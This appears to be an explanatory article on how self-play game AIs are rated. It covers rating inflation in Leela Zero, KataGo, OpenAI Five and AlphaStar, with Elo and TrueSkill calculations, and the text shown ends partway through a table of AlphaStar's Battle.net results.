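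Later researchers tried to place a version of AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, on the human rating scale through games against outside programs. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports estimates from 3,174 to 3,813, based on games against Pachi and GNU Go. Pachi was 1,868 points weaker, a gap large enough to make the exact figure unreliable, according to the paper. The lowest estimate corresponds to a good professional, and the highest is above the top human players, whom *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) rates at about 3,600 to 3,800. The 2026 paper still compares its own network with DeepMind's figures from 2017.

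### Leela Zero's promotion gate

During AlphaGo Zero's training, a new network played 400 games against the current best one every 1,000 steps. It replaced the best network if it won more than 55% of them, a threshold that Silver and colleagues chose "to avoid selecting on noise alone". Whichever network was kept generated the next training games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) explains that AlphaZero dropped this test and always used the latest network.

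Leela Zero, an open-source reproduction of AlphaGo Zero trained on volunteers' computers, kept the rule that a new network had to win at least 55% of about 400 games against the old one to replace it. When a network passed, the project converted its win rate into an Elo difference and added that to the old network's rating. The scale started with random play at zero.

By the summer of 2018, Leela Zero's ratings were close to 12,000. In the Go forum thread *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?*, chut asked why they were so much higher than AlphaGo Master's rating of about 4,700. Another member, moha, replied that the two scales had different starting points and could not be compared, and that luck also had a large effect on Leela Zero's scale.

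A third member, jlt, worked out how much luck a single promotion could involve. If two networks are equally strong, the newcomer's wins in 400 games average 200 with a standard deviation of 10, so it reaches the required 220 about once in 39 tries. It then enters the list at least 35 points above an equally strong network. An equally unlucky newcomer wins 180 games and is not promoted, so its bad luck never enters the ratings. Selecting the best of several noisy results produces this false gain, and Leela Zero could add some of it at every promotion.

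### Matches against the frozen ELF network

An outside opponent became available in May 2018, when Facebook released ELF OpenGo, its reimplementation of AlphaZero. Facebook (2018) first announced that ELF OpenGo had beaten Leela Zero 200–0, then found that Leela Zero had been playing with less time than intended. With 50 seconds a move for both sides, the score was 198–2.

*ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes the early network behind these results, called the prototype. It won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30, which makes a rating lead of at least 317 points very likely. It won a longer match against Leela Zero 980–18, a lead of about 694 points.

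Leela Zero's testers then played their own networks against ELF v0, apparently the same prototype. After each match, they estimated ELF's rating by adding its lead to the Leela Zero network's self-play rating. A forum member called Uberdude collected the results in chut's thread. The table below gives these results, along with ELF's lead recomputed from the win rates.

| Date, 2018 | Leela Zero network | Self-play rating | ELF's win rate | ELF's lead, recomputed | ELF's listed rating |
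|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | #130.5 | 10,730 | 93% | 449 | 11,198 |
| 5 May | #136 | 10,959 | 94% | 478 | 11,444 |
| 20 May | #141 | 11,185 | 90% | 382 | 11,560 |
| 29 July | #157 | 11,806 | 72.5% | 168 | 11,974 |
| 30 July | #159 | 11,844 | 79.5% | 235 | 12,080 |
| 16 August | #166 | 12,065 | 74.0% | 182 | 12,247 |
| 25 August | #172 | 12,236 | 69.7% | 145 | 12,382 |

From 4 May to 30 July, Leela Zero's self-play rating rose by 1,114 points. ELF's rating rose by 882, although ELF had not changed. ELF's listed lead over Leela Zero fell from 468 points to 236, so Leela Zero gained only 232 points on it, about a fifth of the rise in Leela Zero's self-play rating. The recomputed leads give a gain of 214 points, also about a fifth. The two calculations differ mainly on 4 May, when the listed lead corresponds to a win rate of 93.7% instead of 93%.

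The fraction of the rating gain that appeared against ELF depends on which matches one compares. From 5 May to 29 July, Leela Zero gained 310 points against ELF while its rating rose by 847, a fraction of 37%. From 4 May to 25 August, it gained 304 points while its rating rose by 1,506, or 20%. If each match had 400 games, the gain of 214 has a standard error of about 40. Leela Zero clearly improved, but by much less than its ratings implied.

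Between 4 and 5 May the self-play rating rose by 229 points, but ELF won slightly more often than before. Network #157 was the best of the project's smaller networks, which had 15 blocks of layers, and the 20-block networks that replaced it were weaker at first. By 25 August the self-play rating had risen another 430 points, but ELF's lead was only 24 points smaller than it had been against #157. A difference of that size could easily be due to luck, since each match had 400 games.

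ELF v0 was a frozen opponent but not an anchor, because the testers recalculated its rating after every match. If they had fixed it at its 4 May value of 11,198, network #159 would have been rated 10,963 instead of 11,844.

ELF was not fully held out either. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, notes that Leela Zero trained partly on games generated by ELF networks. If this taught Leela Zero to play well specifically against ELF, its 214-point gain overstates its improvement in general strength.

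The size of ELF's lead also depends on the match conditions. It was 694 points in Facebook's long match but 449 in the first of Leela Zero's own tests. Facebook gave both programs equal time, while according to moha, Leela Zero's ratings came from games limited to 3,200 visits (steps of the tree search) per move. The two tests may also have used different networks.

### Lucky promotions or strengths shared by one family

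moha thought luck in promotion matches was the main cause of the inflation, and the numbers allow it. About 28 promotions separate the networks of 4 May and 30 July, so the average promotion added about 40 points to the self-play rating and about 8 to the results against ELF. Suppose every candidate really was 8 points stronger than the network it challenged. About one in 15 would have passed the gate, with an average recorded gain of about 42 points. Luck alone could therefore have produced the whole discrepancy, provided that most candidates failed, as they seem to have done.

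Bill Spight, another forum member, suggested that the gains were real but specific to Leela Zero. In his view, its networks shared strengths and weaknesses, and each new version improved on the strengths while keeping weaknesses that ELF could exploit. He recommended training against ELF for a while.

An extreme case would be the cycle Uberdude imagined in *LZ's progression*, where network A beats B because B misreads ladders, B beats C in capturing races, and C beats A through better judgement of the whole board. If training produced B, A, C and then B again, each network would pass the gate against the one before, and the self-play rating would gain at least 105 points per round without any improvement. As a remedy, he suggested testing each new network against several earlier versions.

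The ELF matches cannot separate the two explanations, because both predict that ELF's lead shrinks much more slowly than Leela Zero's self-play rating grows. New games between old and new Leela Zero networks could separate them. If promotion luck caused all the inflation, network #159 should beat the network of 4 May about 79% of the time, in line with a gain of 232 points. If all 1,114 points were real but applied only against other Leela Zero networks, it should win nearly every game. Matches against more outside programs would show whether ELF was an unusually difficult opponent for Leela Zero.

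Wu later played many games of the first kind, sampling about every fifth Leela Zero network from #30 to #225 and playing about 45 games between every pair fewer than 35 versions apart. Nobody used these games to decide which networks to keep, so promotion luck cannot inflate ratings based on them. Wu also included ELF's final network in these tests, and the last few Leela Zero networks were well ahead of it. He wanted to compare how much computation training took, and did not compare his ratings with the official ones.

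ELF's training provides some evidence that ratings can inflate without lucky promotions. Tian and colleagues saved models at fixed intervals, whether or not they had beaten another model, and rated each from its games against the one before. They describe this self-play rating as "inflated" because it rises whenever a model beats its immediate predecessor, even if the model does worse against older ones, and because it tends to rise further when more models are compared along the way.

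The second effect showed up in the curve, which was higher when networks were compared every 25,000 training steps instead of every 50,000. As with chains of Stockfish releases, gains measured over many short steps can add up to more than one direct match would show.

Tian and colleagues also tried Nash averaging, which rates each model against an equilibrium mixture of all the models, one that no model would beat on average. This rating fell between steps 300,000 and 400,000, showing a loss of strength that did not appear in the self-play rating. The mixture depends on which models are in the pool, so it is not a fixed reference. Their fixed reference was the frozen prototype, and their final model was about 150 points stronger than it.

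### Leela Chess Zero without a gate

Leela Chess Zero, which applied the same approach to chess, soon relaxed its gate for new networks and then dropped it. By the end of March 2018, a new network could replace the old one even if it measured up to 50 Elo points weaker in their match (GK, 2018, *Promoting up to -50 ELO matches now*). The project still calculated its rating curve by adding up the rating differences between successive networks.

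Without a promotion gate, lucky and unlucky match results are equally likely to enter the rating curve, so they no longer bias it upwards, but their errors still accumulate. Borrmann (2018), in *Self Elo*, simulated 100 networks that each gained about one point, with 450 test games per network and 40% draws. Some of the curves climbed steeply and others fell. Each match has a standard error of about 13 points, so the total after 100 matches has a standard error of about 127 points, which is more than the real gain of 100. About one curve in five would end lower than it began.

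A mathematician posting as MathAndreas proposed a frozen reference network in the same discussion. Every new network would play the reference, and the project would rate the reference against conventional chess engines and older references. When the best network got too far ahead, a new reference would replace the old one. If each network played 450 games against the reference, the rating difference between any two networks would have a standard error of about 18 points, regardless of how many networks were between them. This assumes both are fairly close in strength to the reference.

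MathAndreas thought Leela Zero's gate made its curve more useful, even though he believed its ratings were inflated about threefold. Trevor G answered that a curve with a gate is guaranteed to go up, and that many of the networks the gate accepts may be weaker than the ones they replace.

Some users had stopped relying on the official curve months earlier. In April 2018 a contributor to the forum thread *LCZero* called the curve "completely useless", and others measured progress by playing the networks against outside engines. AlwaysHasIt later did this systematically in *Leela Chess Zero Rating List (CCRL Estimate)*, with at least 150 games per network against conventional engines of similar strength.

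| Network | Self-play rating | Estimated CCRL rating |
|---|---|---|
| 41400 | 3024 | 3433 |
| 42000 | 3154 | 3487 |
| 42600 | 3244 | 3461 |
| 42700 | 3275 | 3492 |

From the first network to the last, the self-play rating rose by 251 points and the outside estimate by 59. From 42000 to 42700, they rose by 121 and 5, with a stated error of about 20 points between networks. The ratio resembles Leela Zero's, although the causes may differ. If Laskos's formula for Leela applied here, a real gain of 251 points would have appeared as about 100 against conventional engines. That would explain much but not all of the discrepancy.

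### KataGo's rating games

In David Wu's first long KataGo run, a new network had to win 100 of 200 games against the current one before it could generate training games. A network of equal strength passes this test 53% of the time, so the test screened out little except clearly weaker networks. Wu calculated the ratings from other games, so a lucky pass did not raise a network's rating.

Each KataGo version was also rated through games against randomly chosen Leela Zero networks. The probability of choosing an opponent was proportional to p(1−p), where p was KataGo's estimated chance of winning, which kept most games informative. The final rating fit used about 21,000 games. In three further matches of 400 games each, KataGo beat ELF's final network by 69, 81 and 96 Elo points, the first with equal playouts and the others with equal thinking time. KataGo had trained only on its own games,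 not on games against ELF or Leela Zero.

KataGo's current public run, which began in November 2020, relies on a much larger internal pool. By autumn 2026 volunteers had contributed about 2.1 million rating games and more than 106 million training games. KataGo's training site warns that the ratings "might still be mildly inflated" because the rating games are all between KataGo networks. The run pairs each network with a variety of others to prevent rock-paper-scissors effects. This should also avoid most of the inflation in Leela Zero's ratings, since no rating depends on a single match that the network had to win to enter the list.

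The pool may be less varied than the number of networks suggests. In March 2026 the KataGo project added a strong network that an outside contributor had trained with a different method, but mostly on KataGo's public data. If the data contain few examples of some kind of position, the new network may share the others' weakness in those positions.

Wu, posting as lightvector in *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*, explains that the scale sets random play at zero and that even very old networks keep playing rating games. If new games reduced an early gap from 2,050 points to 2,000, every later network would drop by 50 points without becoming weaker. He therefore advises trusting only differences between networks of similar strength. A lead of 1,150 points means roughly that a chain of six 3-to-1 advantages connects two networks, not that one would beat the other 750 times for each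 loss.

The site also lists a "strongest confidently-rated network", which is the one with the highest rating after subtracting two standard deviations. This penalises networks with few games, but a network can still be chosen partly by luck. The user ez4u noticed that one such network's rating had fallen from above 13,250 after about 2,000 games to 13,227 after 3,292. Wu replied that the rule was only meant to find a reliably good network, and that this one was still among the strongest of its neighbours.

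Rating games give both networks the same number of visits, because volunteers' computers differ too much in speed for equal time to be practical. This favours slower networks, which use more computation per visit. The site estimates that doubling a network's speed is worth 150 to 250 points. The run switched to transformer networks in August 2026, so comparing the old and new types at equal thinking time requires correcting for their speed on the hardware in question.

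Outside comparisons are now occasional checks instead of part of the rating. According to KataGo's training history, the previous run, which ended in June 2020, became significantly stronger than Leela Zero's best 40-block networks. A 2024 version of the history says the current run wins more than 80% or 90% of its games against various benchmark opponents, even when those opponents have much more computing power. This handicap keeps the win rate from saturating but makes the result harder to convert into a rating. The site estimates that a fourfold handicap in computing power would be worth 300 to 500 points. The attacks in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* also succeeded by looking for KataGo's weaknesses, which the benchmark opponents were not trained to do.

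## OpenAI Five and its pool of 83 reference agents

OpenAI trained OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy a building in each other's base. To track its progress between matches with people, OpenAI rated it against frozen opponents. Most of these were earlier versions of OpenAI Five, because OpenAI had no strong programs by other people to test against, as KataGo's developer did. The hand-written program OpenAI used as a baseline could beat beginners but not amateurs, while OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, in April 2019 after ten months of training.

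### Building the scale

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes the method in an appendix. The ratings use TrueSkill, which gives each player a mean skill and an uncertainty. The researchers first had the reference agents play many games against one another and computed their ratings from the results. They then shifted the ratings so that an agent that acts at random was rated 0.

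On this scale the hand-written program is rated about 105 (a chart caption elsewhere in the paper gives 100), and the version that beat OG is rated 254, the highest in the pool. Berner and colleagues state that an agent with a lead of 8.3 points wins about 80% of games. The top agent is therefore about 31 such steps above random play. A direct match could not measure that gap, so the estimate depends on the chain of agents in between.

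Learning is much faster at the bottom of the scale. A second training run, called Rerun, reached 210 points in 13 days and took another 29 days to reach 258. The researchers suggest that consistently beating a bad agent is easier to learn.

### Rating a new version

A separate group of computers rated the learner while it trained:

1. They downloaded the learner's latest parameters.
2. They played that version against reference agents, trying to use only those within 10 points of its current rating.
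3. After each game they updated the learner's rating and left the reference agent's rating unchanged.
4. After 750 games they logged the rating and moved on to the newest version.

This produced a rating about every two hours. Training published new parameters roughly once a minute, so about one version in a hundred received a rating. If the 83 reference agents were evenly spaced, a learner in the middle of the scale would have had six or seven of them within 10 points.

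TrueSkill normally adds a little uncertainty before each game, because people's skill changes over time. The researchers set this addition to zero, which suits a version whose parameters stay the same for all 750 games. Each new version started with the mean rating of the version before it, which gave the matching rule a sensible first estimate. The paper does not specify whether the uncertainty was also reset to its usual starting value. If it was, the first estimate would have had almost no effect on the final rating, but if the small uncertainty left after the previous 750 games carried over, the ratings would have lagged behind an improving learner.

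### What a lead of ten points means

Berner and colleagues state that 10 points correspond to a win rate of 85% for the stronger side and 15% for the weaker. Their printed settings imply a more lopsided match. In TrueSkill, luck makes each player's performance vary around its skill with a standard deviation β. If both skills are known exactly, Herbrich and colleagues give the chance that player 1 wins as

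$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{s_1-s_2}{\sqrt{2}\,\beta}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The paper's β is half of 25/3, or about 4.17, which makes the win rate about 95% at 10 points. The documentation for a Python package that implements the system of Herbrich and colleagues has a code snippet for this formula that also adds the uncertainty in each rating to the denominator. This lowers the predicted win rate when one player has just entered. The table compares the possibilities, leaving draws aside.

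| Calculation | Lead of 8.3 points | Lead of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in the paper | about 80% | 85% |
| Printed settings, both skills well measured | 92.1% | 95.5% |
| Printed settings, one player at the starting uncertainty of 25/3 | 79.2% | 83.6% |
| Logistic curve with the same scale, √2β | 80.4% | 84.5% |

A version's starting uncertainty could explain the stated figures, but only for its first few games. After ten even games against well-measured opponents, the formula gives 94% for a 10-point lead. A logistic curve fits both figures best, so the researchers may have converted points to win rates with a formula like Elo's. Or they may have taken the percentages from actual games, in which case the TrueSkill model fitted Dota 2 imperfectly. The paper does not explain the difference.

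The mismatch matters mainly to readers who want to convert ratings to win rates. If the printed formula is correct, a game at the edge of the window was less informative than the 85% figure suggests, and a rating based only on such games would have 1.75 times the smallest possible standard error instead of 1.4 times. With 750 games, the error from chance would still have been only about 0.3 to 0.6 of a point, depending on the curve and the opponents.

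### Outgrowing the pool

As OpenAI Five surpassed its reference agents, the researchers kept adding stronger ones. They rated each new agent from its games against agents already rated, so a rating logged early in the project could differ from one computed later with more anchors. For the published results, they therefore used a single pool of 83 agents for every training run. Most came from OpenAI Five's history, and some at the lower end of the scale came from smaller experiments.

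A single pool puts all the runs on one scale, but it can't accurately rate agents far stronger than its best member. Rerun eventually won over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five. That implies a lead of about 12 points with the printed formula, or 23 with the conversion stated in the paper. If the final version was about as strong as the one that beat OG, no reference agent was within 10 points of Rerun by then. Measuring further improvement would have required adding a frozen version of Rerun to the pool.

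### Anchors from the learner's own history

The reference agents no longer learned, and their ratings stayed fixed while OpenAI rated a candidate against them. But OpenAI updated their code when its own software or the game changed, so their programs were only partly fixed. The pool was also not held out.

In training, OpenAI Five played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against past versions. The past opponents were there to prevent what Berner and colleagues call strategy collapse, in which an agent learns to beat its immediate predecessor and forgets how to play against anything else. Every tenth version joined the stock of past opponents. Each opponent had a score that determined how often it would play, and the score fell when the learner beat it:

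$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{0.01}{N p_i}$$

Here N is the number of past opponents and $p_i$ is the probability of choosing opponent i, proportional to $e^{q_i}$. The score $q_i$ did not change when the learner lost. Training therefore concentrated on past versions that could still beat the learner, many of which would have been close to it in strength. The anchors chosen by the matching rule came from the same part of the learner's history.

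OpenAI Five could therefore have gained rating points by learning to beat its own saved versions specifically. The risk is smaller for Rerun and the small experiments because they started from scratch and presumably trained against their own past versions, not OpenAI Five's. But all these runs used similar networks, rewards and training methods, so they may have had the same weaknesses.

OpenAI also made decisions based on the ratings. When the learner's rating fell as the researchers phased in a new feature, they went back and introduced it more slowly. In a repeat of the OpenAI Five training, the agents' rating fell once they began using an item called Divine Rapier, but kept rising when the researchers banned the item. These were sensible uses of an automatic test, but the researchers were then using the pool to help choose the training procedure as well as to measure its results.

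Even so, this system avoided the main fault in Leela Zero's official ratings, because it rated each version on that version's games against several anchors rather than on a promotion match.

### Old agents in a new game

Unlike the rules of Go, Dota 2 changed while OpenAI Five trained. OpenAI moved training to a new version of the game three times, in August 2018, December 2018 and April 2019, and each version added items or changed other parts of the game. OpenAI also gave the agent new heroes, actions and game information.

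To avoid restarting training after each change, the researchers altered the trained network to fit the new game while preserving its skill, a process they called surgery. If they added a new piece of information, for example, they gave its connections a weight of zero. The altered network therefore played as before until further training taught it to use the information. A frozen agent gets no further training, so the addition never affects its play.

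Some changes could not preserve play exactly. When OpenAI doubled the size of the network's main memory layer, it had to give the new connections small random weights, and chose the largest weights that did not noticeably lower the rating. Berner and colleagues warn that a frozen past opponent damaged by surgery will play worse forever, because it never trains again.

Even perfect surgery leaves an old agent at a disadvantage, because two agents have to play each other on one version of the game, and the newer agent has trained on it. Berner and colleagues report that this inflated the ratings of newer agents. Suppose a game update makes an anchor rated 200 play like one rated 195. A candidate whose real strength in the new game is 200 will then be rated 205. The researchers can correct this by re-rating the anchor at 195, but the five points the anchor lost will still look like progress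 by the candidate when the two agents are compared.

The published progress curve has this bias because the researchers tested every version of the agent on the final version of the game. They believe the bias contributed to a bend in the curve around the December switch, when the agent also gained control of buyback, an action that brings a dead hero back into play. Readers can't correct for the inflation by subtracting a single figure, because each old agent lost a different amount.

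The same problem affects a direct match. OpenAI (2019) reported that the agent that beat OG won 99.9% of its games against the August 2018 agent, and noted in a footnote that playing on the current version of the game favoured the newer agent. OpenAI wrote that it had no other way to compare agents trained on different versions. A match on the old version would in principle have favoured the older agent, so the two results would have given a range for the real gain. But that would have required converting the newer agent to a game without some of the items and actions it had learned to use.

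### Comparing training settings

The pool is more convincing as a way to compare training settings. In the main small-scale experiments, every run trained and played on the same version of the game, so no run had the advantage of newer rules. The researchers changed one setting at a time and measured how quickly the agent reached ratings of 100, 125, 150 and 175:

$$\text{speedup}(T) = \frac{\text{versions the baseline needs to reach rating } T}{\text{versions the experiment needs to reach rating } T}$$

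A speedup of 2 means that the experiment reached the rating in half as many versions. Stretching part of the rating scale does not change the speedup, provided that stronger agents still get higher ratings, so the uncertainty about what 10 points mean does not affect it.

An agent trained with a batch of 983,000 time steps reached a rating of 175 about 2.5 times as fast as one trained with a batch of 123,000, but each update used eight times as much data. Using each piece of training data two or three times instead of once could halve the speed of learning. In the run that reused data the most, about six times, the agent's rating seems to have levelled off below 75.

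To estimate how much of a difference in rating could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the baseline four times with identical settings. The ratings had a standard deviation of about 2 points. This is several times larger than the likely error from 750 games, so the variation came from training itself, and playing more games against the anchors would hardly have reduced it.

If single runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. One setting would need to finish about 5.5 points ahead for chance to be an unlikely explanation. This threshold is rough because four runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. Most settings had only one run each, and the researchers calculated the uncertainty for these settings from how much sooner or later the agent would have reached a rating 2 points lower or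 higher. The large effect of reusing data easily exceeds that threshold, but small differences between settings may be due to chance.

The choice of test conditions can also favour one training setting. OpenAI trained agents with different numbers of heroes and tested them all with the smallest set of five. An agent trained only on those five had more practice with them. The run with 80 heroes still learned at about 0.8 times the speed of the run with 17, so the larger set slowed learning only modestly, at least early in training.

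### Games against people

Human players had already exposed the limits of bot-only ratings. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes an earlier one-on-one bot whose TrueSkill rating came only from games between bots. The bot beat several top professionals, but OpenAI then let people at a tournament play over 1,000 games against it by any means they liked, and they found three kinds of exploit. In one, a player repeatedly lured the computer-controlled soldiers into chasing them around the map until the bot's tower fell.

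Games against humans tested OpenAI Five independently of its own history. The human players practised on each new version of Dota 2, so changes to the game did not put them at a disadvantage as they did old reference agents. In August 2018 OpenAI Five lost both of its games at The International, the game's world championship. From October to April it won all twelve of its listed games against professional teams, including two against OG. Twelve straight wins make an average win rate below about 78% unlikely. The opponents and some rules changed between events, but the results are good evidence that much of the improvement was real.

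The two wins against OG establish less on their own, because an equally strong team would win both games a quarter of the time. The match was also restricted to 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and hero selection can greatly affect the chance of winning. OpenAI reports that in the second game of a match in August 2018, OpenAI Five estimated its chance of winning at 76.2% after the heroes were chosen. In the third game, the audience picked deliberately bad heroes for it, and it estimated its chance at 2.9% and lost. A single rating averages over such differences, and the average depends on which heroes appear in the rating games.

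After the OG match, OpenAI opened the program to the public for four days to find out whether people could exploit it. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 competitive games. Excluding the 3,140 wins in which the human team abandoned the game, sometimes before play began, it still won 99.0%. The 42 losses came against 29 teams, and Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten of them. That team may have been exceptionally strong, or it may have found a weakness it could exploit repeatedly. None of the 83 reference agents could adapt between games to search for such a weakness.

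## AlphaStar and its separate sets of test opponents

OpenAI took most of its reference agents from the same history of saved versions that OpenAI Five trained against. DeepMind also trained AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II, against saved versions, but built separate sets of opponents for testing. In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each player chooses one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), which have different units. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units, so they have to send out scouts to learn what the opponent is building.

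### The training league

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaStar in a league. Every agent began as a network that imitated human games. Twelve agents then learned by playing for 44 days, while DeepMind regularly added frozen copies of them to the league as permanent opponents. The league had almost 900 players by the end.

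| Learning agent | Number | Opponents | When DeepMind froze a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | 35% latest main agents, 50% frozen players of all kinds, 15% old main agents it could no longer beat and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, or older versions of them while it was losing badly | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps |
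| League exploiter | 6 | Frozen players of all kinds | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |

DeepMind's goal was to make the main agents strong. *AlphaStar* (2019) compares the exploiters to friends who help a player improve by exposing flaws. An exploiter doesn't have to play well against everybody. DeepMind reset the main exploiters to the imitation network each time it froze a copy, so that they would look for new weaknesses.

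Main agents met difficult opponents more often than easy ones. When main agent A drew an opponent from the frozen players, its probability of meeting player B was proportional to

$$(1 - P(A \text{ beats } B))^p$$

With p = 2, for example, the agent would play 25 times as often against a player it beat 50% of the time as against one it beat 90% of the time. This pushes the agent to improve its worst results instead of its average.

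DeepMind rated the frozen players against one another, and the main agents' ratings rose throughout the 44 days. But the main agents also trained against players in this league, so the ratings can't show how strong they are against anyone else. A league can also contain a narrow range of strategies. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) copied AlphaStar's league on a much smaller scale in *TStarBot-X*, and in several repeats their main agent settled on one of two early attacks within a few days. A high rating in such a league mostly measures skill at using and stopping those attacks.

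A single rating per player also described the exploiters poorly. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents.

### Four sets of fixed opponents

DeepMind used four sets of fixed opponents in its AlphaStar tests. Some of these tests were ablations, which remove or add one component at a time to measure how much it contributes.

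| Set | How DeepMind built it | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Validation Agents | Trained to follow 17 hand-picked strategies, such as a cannon rush or early flying units, in a league without exploiters | Testing the main agents against opponents from outside their league |
| Ablation Test Agents | The Validation Agents, plus the first 20 main agents and first 20 league exploiters that the full league produced for Protoss | Elo ratings in the ablations |
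| Fixed Opponents | The full league's first ten Protoss league exploiters, each met equally often | Comparing learning methods by how well an agent learns to beat them |
| Built-in bots | Programs that come with the game, and a bot that never acts | Setting the zero of each rating scale, and testing imitation-trained agents |

The Ablation Test Agents were a good match for the agents they tested. Each ablation trained for at most 10 billion steps, on one map, with Protoss on both sides. The full league's twentieth main agent had trained for 40 billion steps, so the set included opponents with much more training than the candidates, as well as weaker ones. But the candidates and the test agents shared a network design and had both started from training on human games, so they could have had the same weaknesses.

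The test measured how well different methods learned to beat the Fixed Opponents, so these opponents were deliberately not held out. An agent trained with the simplest method reached an average win rate of 49%. Two additions to the method raised this to 73% and then 82%. Ten of the league exploiters in the larger set, the Ablation Test Agents, were also Fixed Opponents, so that set would have been unsuitable for rating these candidates.

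AlphaStar's rating charts use two zero points. The chart of training progress sets zero at the elite bot, one of the stronger built-in bots. The ablations set zero at the bot that never acts, and the elite bot is rated 603. An ablation rating of 1540 is therefore 937 points above the elite bot, but ratings on the two scales are only roughly comparable because they come from different pools. As a check on the ablation scale, an agent that DeepMind allowed no actions was also rated 0.

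Converting these ratings to win rates is harder. Vinyals and colleagues print the Elo formula with e (about 2.718) in place of 10, and approximate it with a normal curve. The imitation-trained agent led the elite bot by 333 points, which would mean a win rate of 70% by the printed formula, 80% by the normal curve and 87% by the usual formula with 10. The agent actually beat the elite bot in 87% of games, or 96% after extra training on games won by top players. The e may therefore be a misprint, although one pairing is not enough to be sure.

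### Average strength and exploitability

The most informative ablation varied the types of agent in the league. DeepMind measured each league by its main agents' Elo rating against the Ablation Test Agents and by the whole league's relative population performance.

| League | Main agents' test Elo | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
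| With main and league exploiters | 1824 | 62% |

Relative population performance is the expected result when two leagues play each other and each chooses the best mixture of its own players, knowing that the other will do the same. If $P_{AB}$ is the table of win rates for league A's players against league B's, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two mixtures, it is

$$\text{RPP} = p_A^{\top} P_{AB}\, p_B$$

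An even match gives 50%. If one league has a weakness, the other can concentrate on the players that exploit it, so the measure shows how exploitable a league is. The figure's caption does not name the opposing league, so the order of the three values is more useful than their exact sizes.

Elo depends on average results, so it can miss a serious weakness. Suppose a candidate plays twenty equally rated opponents and wins 90% of its games against nineteen of them but only 5% against the last. It wins about 86% overall, which puts it 312 points above its opponents. A second candidate wins 80% of its games against each of the twenty, which puts it only 241 points above them. The first candidate is rated higher, but anyone who learns of its weakness can beat it nearly every time. Raising its win rate against the twentieth opponent to 80% would add only about 60 points to its rating.

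The table's Elo ratings also cover only the main agents, while population performance covers the whole league. Adding exploiters to a league increases the number of players to choose from, which can raise its population performance even if the main agents stay the same. Han and colleagues calculated population performance both for whole leagues and for main agents alone. A week of training with a more varied set of exploiters barely changed the whole league's result but clearly raised the main agents' result.

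### Forgetting earlier opponents

DeepMind also measured forgetting, the problem that led OpenAI to train OpenAI Five against its past versions. DeepMind took each agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions and averaged it over training.

| Training opponents | Test Elo | Minimum win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions, equally often (fictitious self-play) | 1143 | 69% |
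| Past versions, with the hardest ones most often | 1273 | 70% |
| Latest version only (naive self-play) | 1519 | 46% |
| Half latest version, half hardest past versions | 1540 | 71% |

The last two methods differ by only 21 Elo points. Each rating came from 11,000 games, which would give a standard error of about 3 points on the usual Elo scale if the players were evenly matched. That error covers only chance in the test games, and OpenAI's repeated Dota 2 runs showed that results can vary more than this between training runs. The 21 points are therefore weak evidence that the mixed method produces a stronger agent. The difference in forgetting is much larger. On average, an agent trained by naive self-play won less than half its games against at least one of its older versions.

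The Elo ratings did not reflect this forgetting because the test opponents did not include past versions of the candidate. A forgotten skill lowers the rating only if the candidate needs it against enough of the test opponents.

Fictitious self-play had the opposite result, with little forgetting but a rating almost 400 points lower. Vinyals and colleagues explain that this method wastes many games on players the agent already beats almost every time.

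The minimum win rate is not a held-out measure, because three of the four methods (all but naive self-play) trained agents directly against past versions, the same kind of opponent used in this test. Those three methods' scores of about 70% show that their agents retained what they had learned, but not that they could handle an unfamiliar strategy.

### Results against the Validation Agents

The Validation Agents were meant to test the main agents against unfamiliar strategies. Vinyals and colleagues report that the main agents did better against the Validation Agents as training went on, and the chart's vertical axis is labelled "Validation strategies beaten (%)". But the caption describes the rising curve as the proportion of Validation Agents that beat the main agents in more than 80 of 160 games, and then takes the rise as evidence of robustness. The preprint and the Nature version both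 have this wording. The caption is almost certainly wrong, since the axis label and the main text agree with each other.

This test counts each strategy as either beaten or not. Winning 81 games out of 160 counts the same as winning all of them, and a main agent exactly as strong as its opponent would pass about 47% of the time by luck. Each of the 17 strategies makes up about 6 percentage points of the total, so an agent that lost every game to one strategy but beat the other sixteen would score 94%.

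The main exploiters also did worse against the rest of the league as training continued, which DeepMind took as further evidence that the main agents had become robust. Huang, Wu and colleagues suggest a less favourable explanation in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*. When they rebuilt AlphaStar's league at Tencent, the exploiters also became less effective later in training, perhaps because searching freely through all possible strategies is a hard way to find a strong agent's weaknesses. Their own system, ROA-Star, gave exploiters particular strategies to follow, and its main agent continued to meet evenly matched exploiters. Fewer successful exploits can therefore mean either that the agent has fewer weaknesses or that the exploiters are searching poorly, and the exploiters' results alone are not enough to tell which.

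### Ratings on Battle.net

DeepMind also tested AlphaStar against people on Battle.net, the game's official online service, which rates players on a scale similar to Elo. The final agents played anonymously on four maps against people who had agreed to take part.

| AlphaStar's race | Wins in 30 games | Rating | Share of ranked players below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 | 6275 | 99.93% |
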